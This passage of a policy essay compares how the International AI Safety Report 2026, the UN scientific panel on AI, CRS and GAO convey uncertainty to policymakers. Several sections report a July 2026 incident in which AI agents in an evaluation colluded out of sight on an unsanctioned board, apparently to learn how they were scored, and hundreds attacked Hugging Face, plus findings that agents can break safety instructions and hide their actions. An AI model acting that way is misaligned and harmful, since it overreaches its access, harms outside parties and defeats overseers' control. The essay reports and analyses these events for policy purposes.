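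These are recommendations in the ordinary sense, though they don't name a law, an agency or a budget. "Must prepare" also takes a position, because someone who thinks loss of control is impossible sees nothing to prepare for. Yet the chapter opens with a warning that including a risk does not necessarily mean it requires policy action. The sentence does, however, address officials who already work on the problem, and the same passage says that restricting AI in critical settings could sacrifice some of its benefits. The advice is mild enough that most experts could probably accept it, but for the same reason it settles little.

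Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that if algorithms improve at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But its upper bound is a sixfold improvement each year, which comes to about 1,300 times over four years. A range of 10 to 100 fits annual improvements of roughly two to three times. At either rate, a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover, so a regulator would have to lower it or find another test. The report mentions only the need for adaptable frameworks.

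Bengio gave his own advice outside the report, in an edition of TIME's AI newsletter titled *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials and the Business of Pharma*. He said that a wise strategy for governments and businesses was to "prepare for all the plausible scenarios", which is nearly the same as the report's sentence about contingency planning. This is good advice for measures that are cheap or that a government can hold in reserve, but it is less helpful for expensive ones. A large programme to retrain workers for rapid automation would waste money if progress stalled, so a finance ministry will want to know how likely each scenario is.

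### Two statements of uncertainty and later events

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and events soon tested parts of it, including a forecast about mathematics. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, an unpublished set of mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected many of the problems in June. Still, a model that solves nearly all the research-level problems has almost certainly passed the level forecast for 2030 on the undergraduate-level ones.

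The executive summary's range, from stagnation to dramatic acceleration, covered this outcome, as it would have covered almost any other. The experts' median forecast was too cautious, though one early result does not prove that they were badly calibrated. Because they gave numbers, a minister can see in which direction they erred and ask them to revise, which she can't do with the summary's range.

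The other statement concerns researchers' worry that AI agents working together might collude or fail in the same way at once. Bengio and colleagues write that empirical evidence for this remains limited. They also write that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the behaviours relevant to loss of control, in specific laboratory settings, and that the models showing them typically failed in basic ways or were caught.

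In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

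The report had described most of the factors in the incident, including collusion between agents, models that exploit loopholes in tests, and the danger of giving agents too much access. The incident also did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still move to contain the agents, and regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as is known, extremely costly. It therefore does not contradict the report's claim that current systems lacked the capabilities for that scenario.

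But nothing in these passages would have led a minister to expect hundreds of agents to attack an outside company five months later. The section on loss of control treats tests mainly as places where dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed, but in this case the harm began in the test itself. "Evidence remains limited" fairly described what researchers knew in late 2025, but a reader who took it to mean that such an event was unlikely would have misread it. The report could have made that misreading less likely by estimating the chance of such an event within a year.

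### Convergence among experts and the loss of American support

Bengio presented the edition as a sign that the debate had matured. He said opinion and theory had driven the argument over AI risk in late 2023. He and his colleagues now claimed a high degree of convergence on the core findings, though some questions remained divisive. Convergence is plausible for some kinds of misuse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using AI in their operations. Experts have not converged on loss of control, or on AI's effect on jobs, whose size economists still dispute. Without a count of how many experts held each view in successive editions, outsiders cannot check how far opinion has moved.

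Governments were less united in supporting the report than before. The United States commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one, Bengio confirmed. China, the United Kingdom and the European Union all supported it, according to TIME. The United States is also missing from the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the earlier US nominee, did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or was simply retreating from international agreements, as it had in January when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

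The decision weakens the argument that a report without recommendations can keep the support of rival states. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, withdrew even though the report recommended nothing. Supporting it would have committed the country to little, since the report does not claim to represent any government's views. A report with recommendations might have lost China's support as well, but it is impossible to tell from this case.

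### What the New Delhi summit did with the report

According to the report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), its findings would "inform discussions" at the summit. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Bengio spoke about the report at an event in the Canadian Embassy, but by video link because road closures had left him stuck in traffic.

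Safety was the sole focus of the first two summits but one theme among many at India's, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift towards AI adoption and economic development. The summit's declaration, endorsed by 92 countries and organisations (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), does not mention the report. On safety, it recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks. It describes a shared collection of technical tools as "voluntary and non-binding".

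The United States did not support the report, but it endorsed this declaration less than three weeks after the report appeared. At the summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because the declaration imposes no obligations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

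Comparing a draft of the summit's declaration with the final text offers a rare check on the report's influence. The draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is a revised version that officials circulated on 10 February, a week after the report came out. Negotiators made no changes to its passage on secure and trusted AI before the final declaration. They could have drawn on the report before 10 February, but neither version refers to it or to any of its findings. The summit also produced voluntary commitments on frontier AI, which covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving its performance in under-represented languages. According to Perrigo, these made no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

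## The UN scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must present its annual report to governments at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, in a resolution it adopted without a vote. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, reaches ministers only if the host of the next summit puts it on the agenda.

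### Who sits on the Panel and what it may say

The Panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", along with thematic briefs on any subjects the Panel thinks necessary, and limits the work to non-military AI. It does not define "non-prescriptive", so it is unclear whether the Panel may compare policy options or call an existing policy a failure. The resolution describes the assessments only as "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and does not mention disagreement. The task of documenting scientific consensus and disagreements appears in the Panel's own description of its mandate.

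The Secretary-General chooses 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to TradeArabia. States may nominate people, but members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Two members are American and two are Chinese. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

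Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance, while richer countries opposed giving governments any channel for influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies out, although four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution with no rules of procedure. They appoint the Panel's members but do not approve what it writes.

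### The IPCC model

At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts, and then approve the summary for policymakers line by line in a plenary session. The scientists who wrote the underlying report attend and check that each change is consistent with it.

The IPCC also uses calibrated uncertainty language, meaning fixed words for stated ranges of probability or levels of confidence. Its main terms for probability are these:

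| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale rates confidence from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. Judging these separately helps clarify what "experts disagree" means. Low agreement despite strong evidence suggests that scientists read the same data differently. If agreement is high but the evidence is weak, they may share a view that nobody has tested much.

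The probability scale would also help the minister somewhat. If experts called loss of control "very unlikely", she would know they put its probability at 10% or less, but a safeguard that is worth its cost at any probability above 1% could still be worth buying.

Critics accuse the IPCC of tacitly prescribing policy. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, makes the same complaint about the AI panel. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, despite the Panel's promise of "balanced analysis". The Panel warns that a few companies control AI, yet it favours spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which would require investment from those companies. McNeil is right that the Panel hardly discusses whether a country should adopt AI at all, though it does warn that countries relying on foreign models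 may lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

Line-by-line approval by governments offers political legitimacy, though it would not make such choices neutral. A government that has accepted a sentence in plenary can't easily dismiss it as foreign or partisan when negotiations begin. But approval takes time and sometimes removes content. In 2014, governments cut figures that grouped countries by income from the IPCC's summary on reducing emissions, although the material stayed in the underlying report. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

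### How the preliminary report handles disagreement

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in person. Its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa told reporters that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule is sensible for facts, but on disputed questions it gives members a reason to drop the subject or find wording that none of them will oppose, when their mandate, as they describe it, is to report the dispute.

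The chapter on the economy comes closest to explaining why experts disagree. Conservative estimates are that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. Other economists expect national income to be 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The survey's most useful result, given in a footnote, is that most of the disagreement remains even when the experts assume the same rate of AI progress. They disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI. A labour minister could conclude that better data on hiring would help her more than another forecast of AI's capabilities.

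She would have to be careful with the numbers, though, because the report describes the economists' median of about 1.2% a year by 2030 in two ways. The main text calls it AI's contribution, while the footnote calls it total factor productivity growth, which would include everything else that raises productivity. If the main text is right, AI would add more than 12% over a decade at that rate, at least twelve times the conservative estimate. If the footnote is right, AI's share could be very small.

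The Panel also explains a conflict between studies too quickly. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel calls this evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It may be, but the American figure is specific to young workers, and the gap could also come from differences in the workers studied or the methods used. A country that copied Danish labour institutions because of this comparison might not get the same results. Later in the report, the Panel says more cautiously that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

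Its treatment of elections is inconsistent in the same way. In the chapter on the evidence, the Panel states that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Fifteen pages later, in a box on elections, it reports that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and others contest this. The box includes Romania's annulled presidential election, in which the role of a social media platform is still in dispute. The Panel doesn't say who the experts are, how many take each side, or what evidence would settle the matter. Someone who reads only the earlier chapter won't learn that experts disagree.

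The Panel mostly presents a single view of the future of AI itself. It describes the field as moving towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", and lists short-term, medium-term and long-term developments along one path, with no dates and no scenario in which progress stalls. It also writes that the risk of losing control grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act. The preliminary report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, but omits that report's statement that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. It says the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not use a likelihood scale like the IPCC's, so readers cannot tell how probable the Panel thinks this is.

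The report ends by listing seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and the effectiveness of existing governance. The list is a good agenda for research funders. The Panel is frank about biological weapons, finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make them but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. The list omits the speed of future progress and the likelihood of loss of control, although experts disagree about both more sharply than about almost anything on it. A minister who took the list as complete would think those two questions were closer to settled than the seven on it.

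### Findings that amount to recommendations

The Panel calls for independent evaluation and common standards several times, with varying force. It writes that without standardized assessment by independent third parties, as in medicine and aviation, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". This is a finding, so a minister who trusts the developers could accept it fully and still do nothing.

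Other sentences in the report are recommendations, which leave a policymaker less room to decide for herself. The Panel sees an "urgent need for standards", says that agentic AI "demands action", and wants evaluation standards to mature alongside deployment, not after it. It says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the most urgent shift "required" on disinformation is from moderating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems. It also rejects a ban on all access to generative AI for minors because this would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health. Some of these positions may well be correct, but anyone who thinks regulation does more harm than good would disagree with them even while accepting all the report's facts.

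It is hard to say whether the Panel has exceeded its mandate, because the Assembly did not define "non-prescriptive" or assign anyone to check compliance. Under the IPCC's procedure, a government that objected to the word "required" could have delayed approval of the line until the plenary agreed on another word. The Panel's independence from governments protects its science but also lets it give advice that governments never agreed to receive.

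The advice is also general. The Panel does not say who should evaluate the models, what access evaluators should have by law, or how much this would cost. When the Panel does name an institution, it is often the UN. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists, and says that a global fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. A sceptical policymaker could fairly point out that the UN also runs the Panel's secretariat.

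A table in the report compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from fully proprietary to openly developed, without recommending one. With a proprietary model, outsiders have no control and the developer has the greatest ability to prevent misuse, though even that is "currently insufficient". Publishing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, gives outsiders some control but leaves the developer with almost no means of preventing misuse. A government can learn more from seeing what it would give up under each policy than from being told that standards are urgent.

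### "Do not wait"

The people who presented the report were much blunter than its text. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait", Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). The Panel had described the evidence dilemma, and Guterres resolved it in favour of acting. As a political officer he is entitled to do so, and a report without recommendations depends on someone else to draw the conclusion. But he also said that "the science is here", although the report lists seven subjects on which the science is inconclusive.

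The co-chairs' statements are harder to separate from the report because they helped write it. Ressa summed up the report this way: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed". In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), she warns that humanity will fail to realize AI's gains if the world stays on its present course, but she gives no probability for this forecast. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, whose office coordinates the secretariat, went further, calling the findings "independently verified, and impossible to set aside" in a United Nations press release. The Panel itself calls the report a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which was still to come.

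Journalists mixed the scientists' text with the politicians' advice. The National wrote that the report "urged governments" to cooperate and invest in expertise, and that Guterres "echoed that call". The Indian Express put the advice in its headline, *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. These readings are understandable, given how often the Panel writes that something is needed. Coverage of the 2024 interim report had led with experts who could not agree, but this report, the same kind of document under the same scientist, was covered as a call to act. The difference comes partly from the text, which says much less about disagreement, and partly from the officials who introduced it.

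### What governments did with it in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July, five days after publication. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a one-hour presentation by the Panel in the programme. Counts differ, but between 3,000 and 4,200 people from more than 160 countries took part. The participants could not adopt rules, because the resolution makes the Dialogue a place for discussion and asks its co-chairs only for a summary.

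That summary identifies "four areas of emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first includes the point that countries need to build capacity, not only gain access to AI. The Panel had said the same in one of its headings, so the summary may reflect its influence. But governments already held this view, and the Panel may have given them a source to cite for it. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in written submissions to consultations that began in January, while most other groups put safety first.

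The Panel's warnings about control had less visible effect on the statements governments made in Geneva than its pages on inequality. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, finds that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme likely to produce commitments. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules but said very little about where states might prevent AI from threatening peace or security.

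Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentions the Panel's presentation in its last paragraph, but no decision that followed from it. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that week that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Straight after the Dialogue, the UN did launch a commission of political leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the scientific panel, signed an open letter objecting that the commission had no members from civil society or universities. She could do this in her own name, much as Bengio gives advice outside the reports he chairs.

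### The September brief on the Hugging Face attack

The Panel's first thematic brief appeared on 21 September, nine weeks after OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, treats uncertainty better than the July report did. The Panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This guards against misreading "evidence remains limited" as "unlikely".

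The release also draws two lessons, which call for different policies. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity practices were neglected, and a regulator could enforce them. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would contain such agents for a while but would not change how companies train them. The Panel doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed, which a regulator with limited money would want to know.

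The definition of loss of control has changed again, and the Panel now uses the term for any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The July attack did not meet the narrower definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, but under the Panel's wording someone could argue that it was a loss of control, because nobody was reliably directing 700 agents while they attacked another company. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact of the incident and still give a minister opposite answers about whether it was a loss of control.

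### One body or two

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University's Martin School published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which proposed dividing this work. The UN would lead a broad assessment with political backing from many states, and independent scientists would produce a faster, more technical one on the risks of advanced AI. The paper argued that a single body could hardly be both representative enough for 193 governments and quick enough to keep up with the technology.

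Something like this division now exists, but the UN Panel has not developed as the proposal predicted. It has worked fast, producing a full report in about three months and a brief in nine weeks, because it skipped government approval, the step that would have given it the kind of political legitimacy the IPCC has. Both scientific bodies are therefore fairly quick, and neither has a text that governments have agreed to. Together they cover more topics than one would alone, since the Panel includes languages, children's rights and the economies of poorer countries, most of which the 2026 safety report leaves out.

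The Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report 2026 are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and the Panel takes the evidence dilemma and several of its points about safety from the Safety Report. A minister who finds the same warning in both may think two groups of scientists reached it separately, when the Panel's report partly repeats the other. Separate chairs would help, as would a note in each report of which findings its writers had assessed themselves.

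The argument for two bodies is still sound if one does the political work. The IPCC's method would suit a page or two of core findings, with probabilities. Governments would approve these once a year, while the Panel would keep control of its full report and briefs. Negotiators might weaken the findings, as they have with climate summaries, but readers could compare them with the scientists' own text. The Dialogue's next meeting, in New York in May 2027, already provides an occasion for this under the resolution. The Panel will present its next annual report there, and the session's co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

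## Research Service and GAO reports to the US Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) makes no recommendations, partly because it works for members of both parties. It calls itself "nonpartisan shared staff" in the disclaimer to its two-page brief *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Serving both parties does not fully explain the practice, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves the same members and often makes recommendations. GAO made 35 in a December 2023 audit of how agencies use AI. Federal law and guidance already set out what the agencies should do, so the auditors could check whether they had done it. CRS's reports on regulating AI come earlier, when Congress has not yet decided what the law should require. GAO also makes no recommendations when it studies a new technology at that stage, and lists policy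 options instead.

### The cases for and against regulation

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025), the Congressional Research Service analyst Laurie Harris divides the debate into three camps. Supporters of broad federal rules expect them to help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty and raising public trust. Opponents say that the industry is already regulating itself, and that more rules would stifle innovation while competition with other countries is growing. A third group calls this a false choice and prefers targeted, flexible rules that vary with the technology and its use.

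Unlike the international reports, which group experts by what they believe about AI, Harris groups people by the policy they want. Harris's grouping suits members of Congress, who have to vote for or against a policy, but it makes it harder to see why people disagree. Supporters and opponents of regulation both say they want innovation, but they disagree about whether rules help or hinder it, which researchers could investigate by comparing places with different rules. They may also disagree about how much innovation is worth giving up for safety, which research cannot settle. A senator who knows only which policy a witness supports can't tell which of these disagreements is behind the witness's position.

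Harris then details each side's arguments. Supporters want to prevent harm from systems that behave dangerously or unpredictably, protect people from discrimination, and settle who is liable when AI makes a mistake. Opponents think existing laws can deal with these risks. They say that good rules are hard to write for such a fast-changing technology, that small companies would struggle most with the cost of compliance, and that rules could discourage experiments that would make AI safer. Some also fear the United States would lose its lead over China.

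The footnotes to this passage are less balanced than the text. For the opponents, Harris cites Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and a Brookings Institution article by Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis. For the worry about China, she cites Stanford University's annual AI Index. For the other side, she names nobody who argues that AI systems are dangerous. She cites the International Organization for Standardization for a definition of safety, and Julie Heng of the Center for Strategic and International Studies for the claim that good regulation can offer "stability and clarity for innovation". The title of Heng's essay, "Moving Beyond the Regulation/Deregulation Trap", suggests that she belongs in the third camp.

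The longest quotation in the passage, however, is an argument for acting, by Florence G'sell of Stanford. She concedes that regulation may backfire but writes that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information before they act". She is answering what the international reports call the evidence dilemma, and Harris neither endorses her answer nor gives an opponent's reply. Readers could conclude that CRS leans either way, depending on whether they remember the footnotes or the quotation.

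Harris has some evidence on the central question, though she does not use it to judge the two cases. She reports that Meta and Apple declined to launch some AI products in the European Union, which has a broad AI law, and blamed regulatory uncertainty. This gives the opponents only limited support, because the companies also complained about EU rules on data protection and digital markets, and most of the AI law did not yet apply. Other analysts expect the law to help European developers, who could follow one standard instead of a different one in each country. Harris sensibly concludes that the law's effect will depend on details that European officials had yet to decide.

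China is a harder case for the opponents, because it has adopted numerous AI regulations and is still closing the gap with the United States. Perhaps the rules do little damage, or perhaps state support offsets it. The Congressional Research Service report says the second explanation might be true but does not discuss the first. Harris could have stated both without taking a side on any bill, and this would have shown a senator that the warning about losing to China depends on a claim that nobody in the report has tested.

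### What "Congress might consider" leaves open

The report ends with policy options. The first is to add no new laws and rely on the powers agencies already have. This would place no new burden on developers, but states would keep passing their own laws. In 2025, legislators in at least 48 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI by late April. Companies complain about the cost of following many different laws, and Harris notes that the cost may be heaviest for small ones. This gives an opponent of federal rules who wants to protect startups a reason to reconsider, even though CRS doesn't advise her to do so.

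Most of the other options have less analysis behind them. Suppose a senator has to vote on a bill that would require developers to have their AI systems independently audited. She will read that some analysts want professional auditors because they think auditors could hold developers accountable without discouraging innovation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2023 for independent audits and an agency to license powerful AI. Other analysts object that licensing would keep out startups and open-source developers. Harris also lists bills with related requirements, which would save the senator's staff a lot of searching.

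The passage does not cover what audits cost, what access auditors need, what should happen when a system fails, or who would check the auditors. The section on Britain does, though, describe a House of Lords bill that would create an authority to accredit auditors. An analyst could answer these questions for several audit designs without choosing one. When CRS writes that "Congress might consider" an option, it leaves the reader some choices that only Congress can make, but also much work that CRS could do.

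The two-page brief on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, has the same weakness. It asks whether regulators have the authority and resources to oversee these tools and, if not, what powers they need. The second question is political, but the first is partly a matter of law and staffing, and CRS employs people who could answer it. A senator might get more help by calling one of them than by reading the brief, and CRS publishes a list of its AI experts for this purpose.

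*Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), an earlier CRS overview, covers the debate in less detail. It does not divide opinion into camps for and against regulation, and it ends with questions such as how Congress might support innovation while minimizing harm. Both reports quote the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warning that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy. Both also mention the suspicion that technology companies ask for regulation to protect their own interests. The later report improves on the earlier one mainly by replacing open questions with actions and bills.

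In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to report their legal powers over AI. Harris wrote in 2023 that few agencies seemed to have given full public answers, and she repeated this almost word for word in 2025, adding that Congress could ask the agencies itself, order GAO to investigate, pass a law requiring answers, or question officials about them. This is probably as close as a CRS analyst can come to a recommendation. It is also the most useful passage in the options section, because a committee could start any of these steps the next day.

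The June 2025 overview has no obvious successor. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of selected reports, still includes it but has dropped the 2023 overview. The newer reports cover narrower subjects, such as chatbots as companions, algorithmic discrimination and an executive order on advanced AI. A member who wants a general account therefore has to use one more than a year old. That overview gives August 2026 as the start date for EU duties on high-risk AI, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

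### GAO's policy options

GAO began assessing new technologies in 2002, seven years after Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and made the work permanent in 2008. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines policy options as a menu of actions that policymakers could take to increase a technology's benefits or reduce its problems. These options "do not endorse a particular course of action" and are addressed to policymakers in general, including companies and standards bodies, whereas an audit recommendation normally names the agency that should act.

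GAO staff must state a policy objective before they list any options, and a report without an objective contains no options. This is good practice, since nobody can compare policies without knowing what they are meant to achieve. It also means that the list of options is not neutral about goals. Almost everyone would accept a goal as broad as reducing the harm from AI, but a narrower one could exclude policies that some members of Congress prefer before the analysis began.

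GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment, appeared in April 2025 at the request of members of Congress. It has three options for each kind of effect. In the summary table, GAO puts advantages and drawbacks in a single column. Separating them for the effects on people shows how unevenly GAO filled it:

| Option | How policymakers could carry it out | Advantages GAO lists | Drawbacks GAO lists |
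|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the status quo | Continue the government's current efforts | None | Current policies, some only partly in force, may not fully address the problems |
| Encourage the use of AI frameworks | Developers set rules for users; government promotes existing guides to managing risk | Developers can manage risks better and tell the public more | Testing and outside review may be inadequate, costly and slow; the guides may not cover new developments |
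| Share best practices and establish standards | Industry or standards bodies find out where standards would help most | None stated directly | Sharing may need new arrangements; agreement takes time and money |

GAO's table lists a drawback of the status quo but no advantage, even though the status quo has the obvious advantage of costing nothing extra. GAO makes a similar point about the status quo for environmental effects. Its staff may have thought the point too obvious to repeat, but a reader who compares the rows will think the case for doing nothing is weaker than it is.

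### One option in both formats

Both agencies discuss the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so readers can compare what a senator would learn from each agency.

GAO's second option is for the government to encourage developers to use this guide or a similar one written by GAO. The senator would learn that developers could use it to identify risks and become more open about them. She would also learn that outside reviewers might charge a lot, take a long time and still miss something, and that a guide written for today's systems might not fit the next ones. The table does not define "encourage". The government could publish a statement, pay for training, or buy AI only from companies that follow the guide, and these would differ greatly in cost and effect.

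CRS says more about what Congress can do and less about what could go wrong. Harris explains that NIST developed the guide with companies and civil society groups because a law required it to. She suggests that Congress could have the guide adapted for particular industries or small businesses, and reports that many public comments on the Trump administration's AI plan supported the guide. She also describes a pending bill under which NIST and the Department of Energy would set up facilities for testing AI that federal agencies use. She gives no reason in this passage to doubt that the guide works.

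GAO's format is more useful for choosing between policies because it lists a drawback next to each option, which is closer to what an honest broker would provide. The CRS format is more useful to someone who has already chosen and needs a bill to amend. A senator would do best to read both, though neither would give her an estimate of how much the policies it describes would reduce the risk.

GAO also offers a narrower range of options than CRS. In its summary table, every new action to address the effects on people involves encouragement or cooperation, and none is a legal requirement to test a model, license it or report an accident. CRS analyses each option less but does mention audits and licences. The handbook warns that GAO's lists may not be exhaustive, but a busy reader could easily mistake a table of six options for the full range.

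The lack of requirements among GAO's options matters most where GAO describes missing evidence. GAO finds that companies generally do not report how much energy and water generative AI uses. Its option is to encourage them to share the figures, though it warns that they may not want to release information they consider proprietary. The table omits the obvious next option, which is to require disclosure with some protection for trade secrets. GAO also says that the risks to people are hard to assess partly because developers withhold key technical information, but it lists better data reporting as an option only for environmental effects.

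GAO treats uncertain risks differently from CRS. Its assessment covers five problems for people, which the trade publication MeriTalk lists as lack of accountability, unintentional bias, unsafe systems, cybersecurity and lack of data privacy. In the summary, GAO says that definitive statements are difficult because the technology changes quickly and companies disclose too little, and that estimates vary widely because data are lacking. The summary does not present opposing groups of experts.

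For energy use, GAO's approach is more useful than reporting that experts disagree, because it explains why the estimates differ and what would bring them together. The approach works less well for unsafe systems. GAO's examples of that risk are false information, undesirable content and help for people with malicious aims, all of which could be observed today. The summary does not mention loss of control, the risk on which experts differ most. Better data from companies would help with that dispute but would not end it, because the dispute is also about systems that nobody has built.

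GAO has continued to use policy options in newer work. Its May 2026 framework for assessing how well the United States competes in AI has four steps, the last of which includes policy options. GAO also began an assessment of AI in cybersecurity that month. According to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a database of technology assessments, GAO will examine what policy options, "if any", could help.

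### The Office of Technology Assessment

GAO's format has a precedent in the reports of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which also listed options and mostly avoided recommendations. OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. When OTA reviewed its own work in 1993, majority and minority congressional staff praised the agency, and one staff member called it the "most effective" of the comparable organizations. Most staff thought its reports were objective, with some lapses.

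They were less happy about how long the reports took to write and to read. Some arrived after the pressure to legislate had built up. Four former congressional staff members evaluated 12 reports and found a third of them so badly organized that they were extremely difficult to use. Most current staff said they normally had time only for the summary, so the person who drafts a bill may never see a drawback that GAO explains only in the body of a report. This is a good reason to judge GAO's assessment by its summary table.

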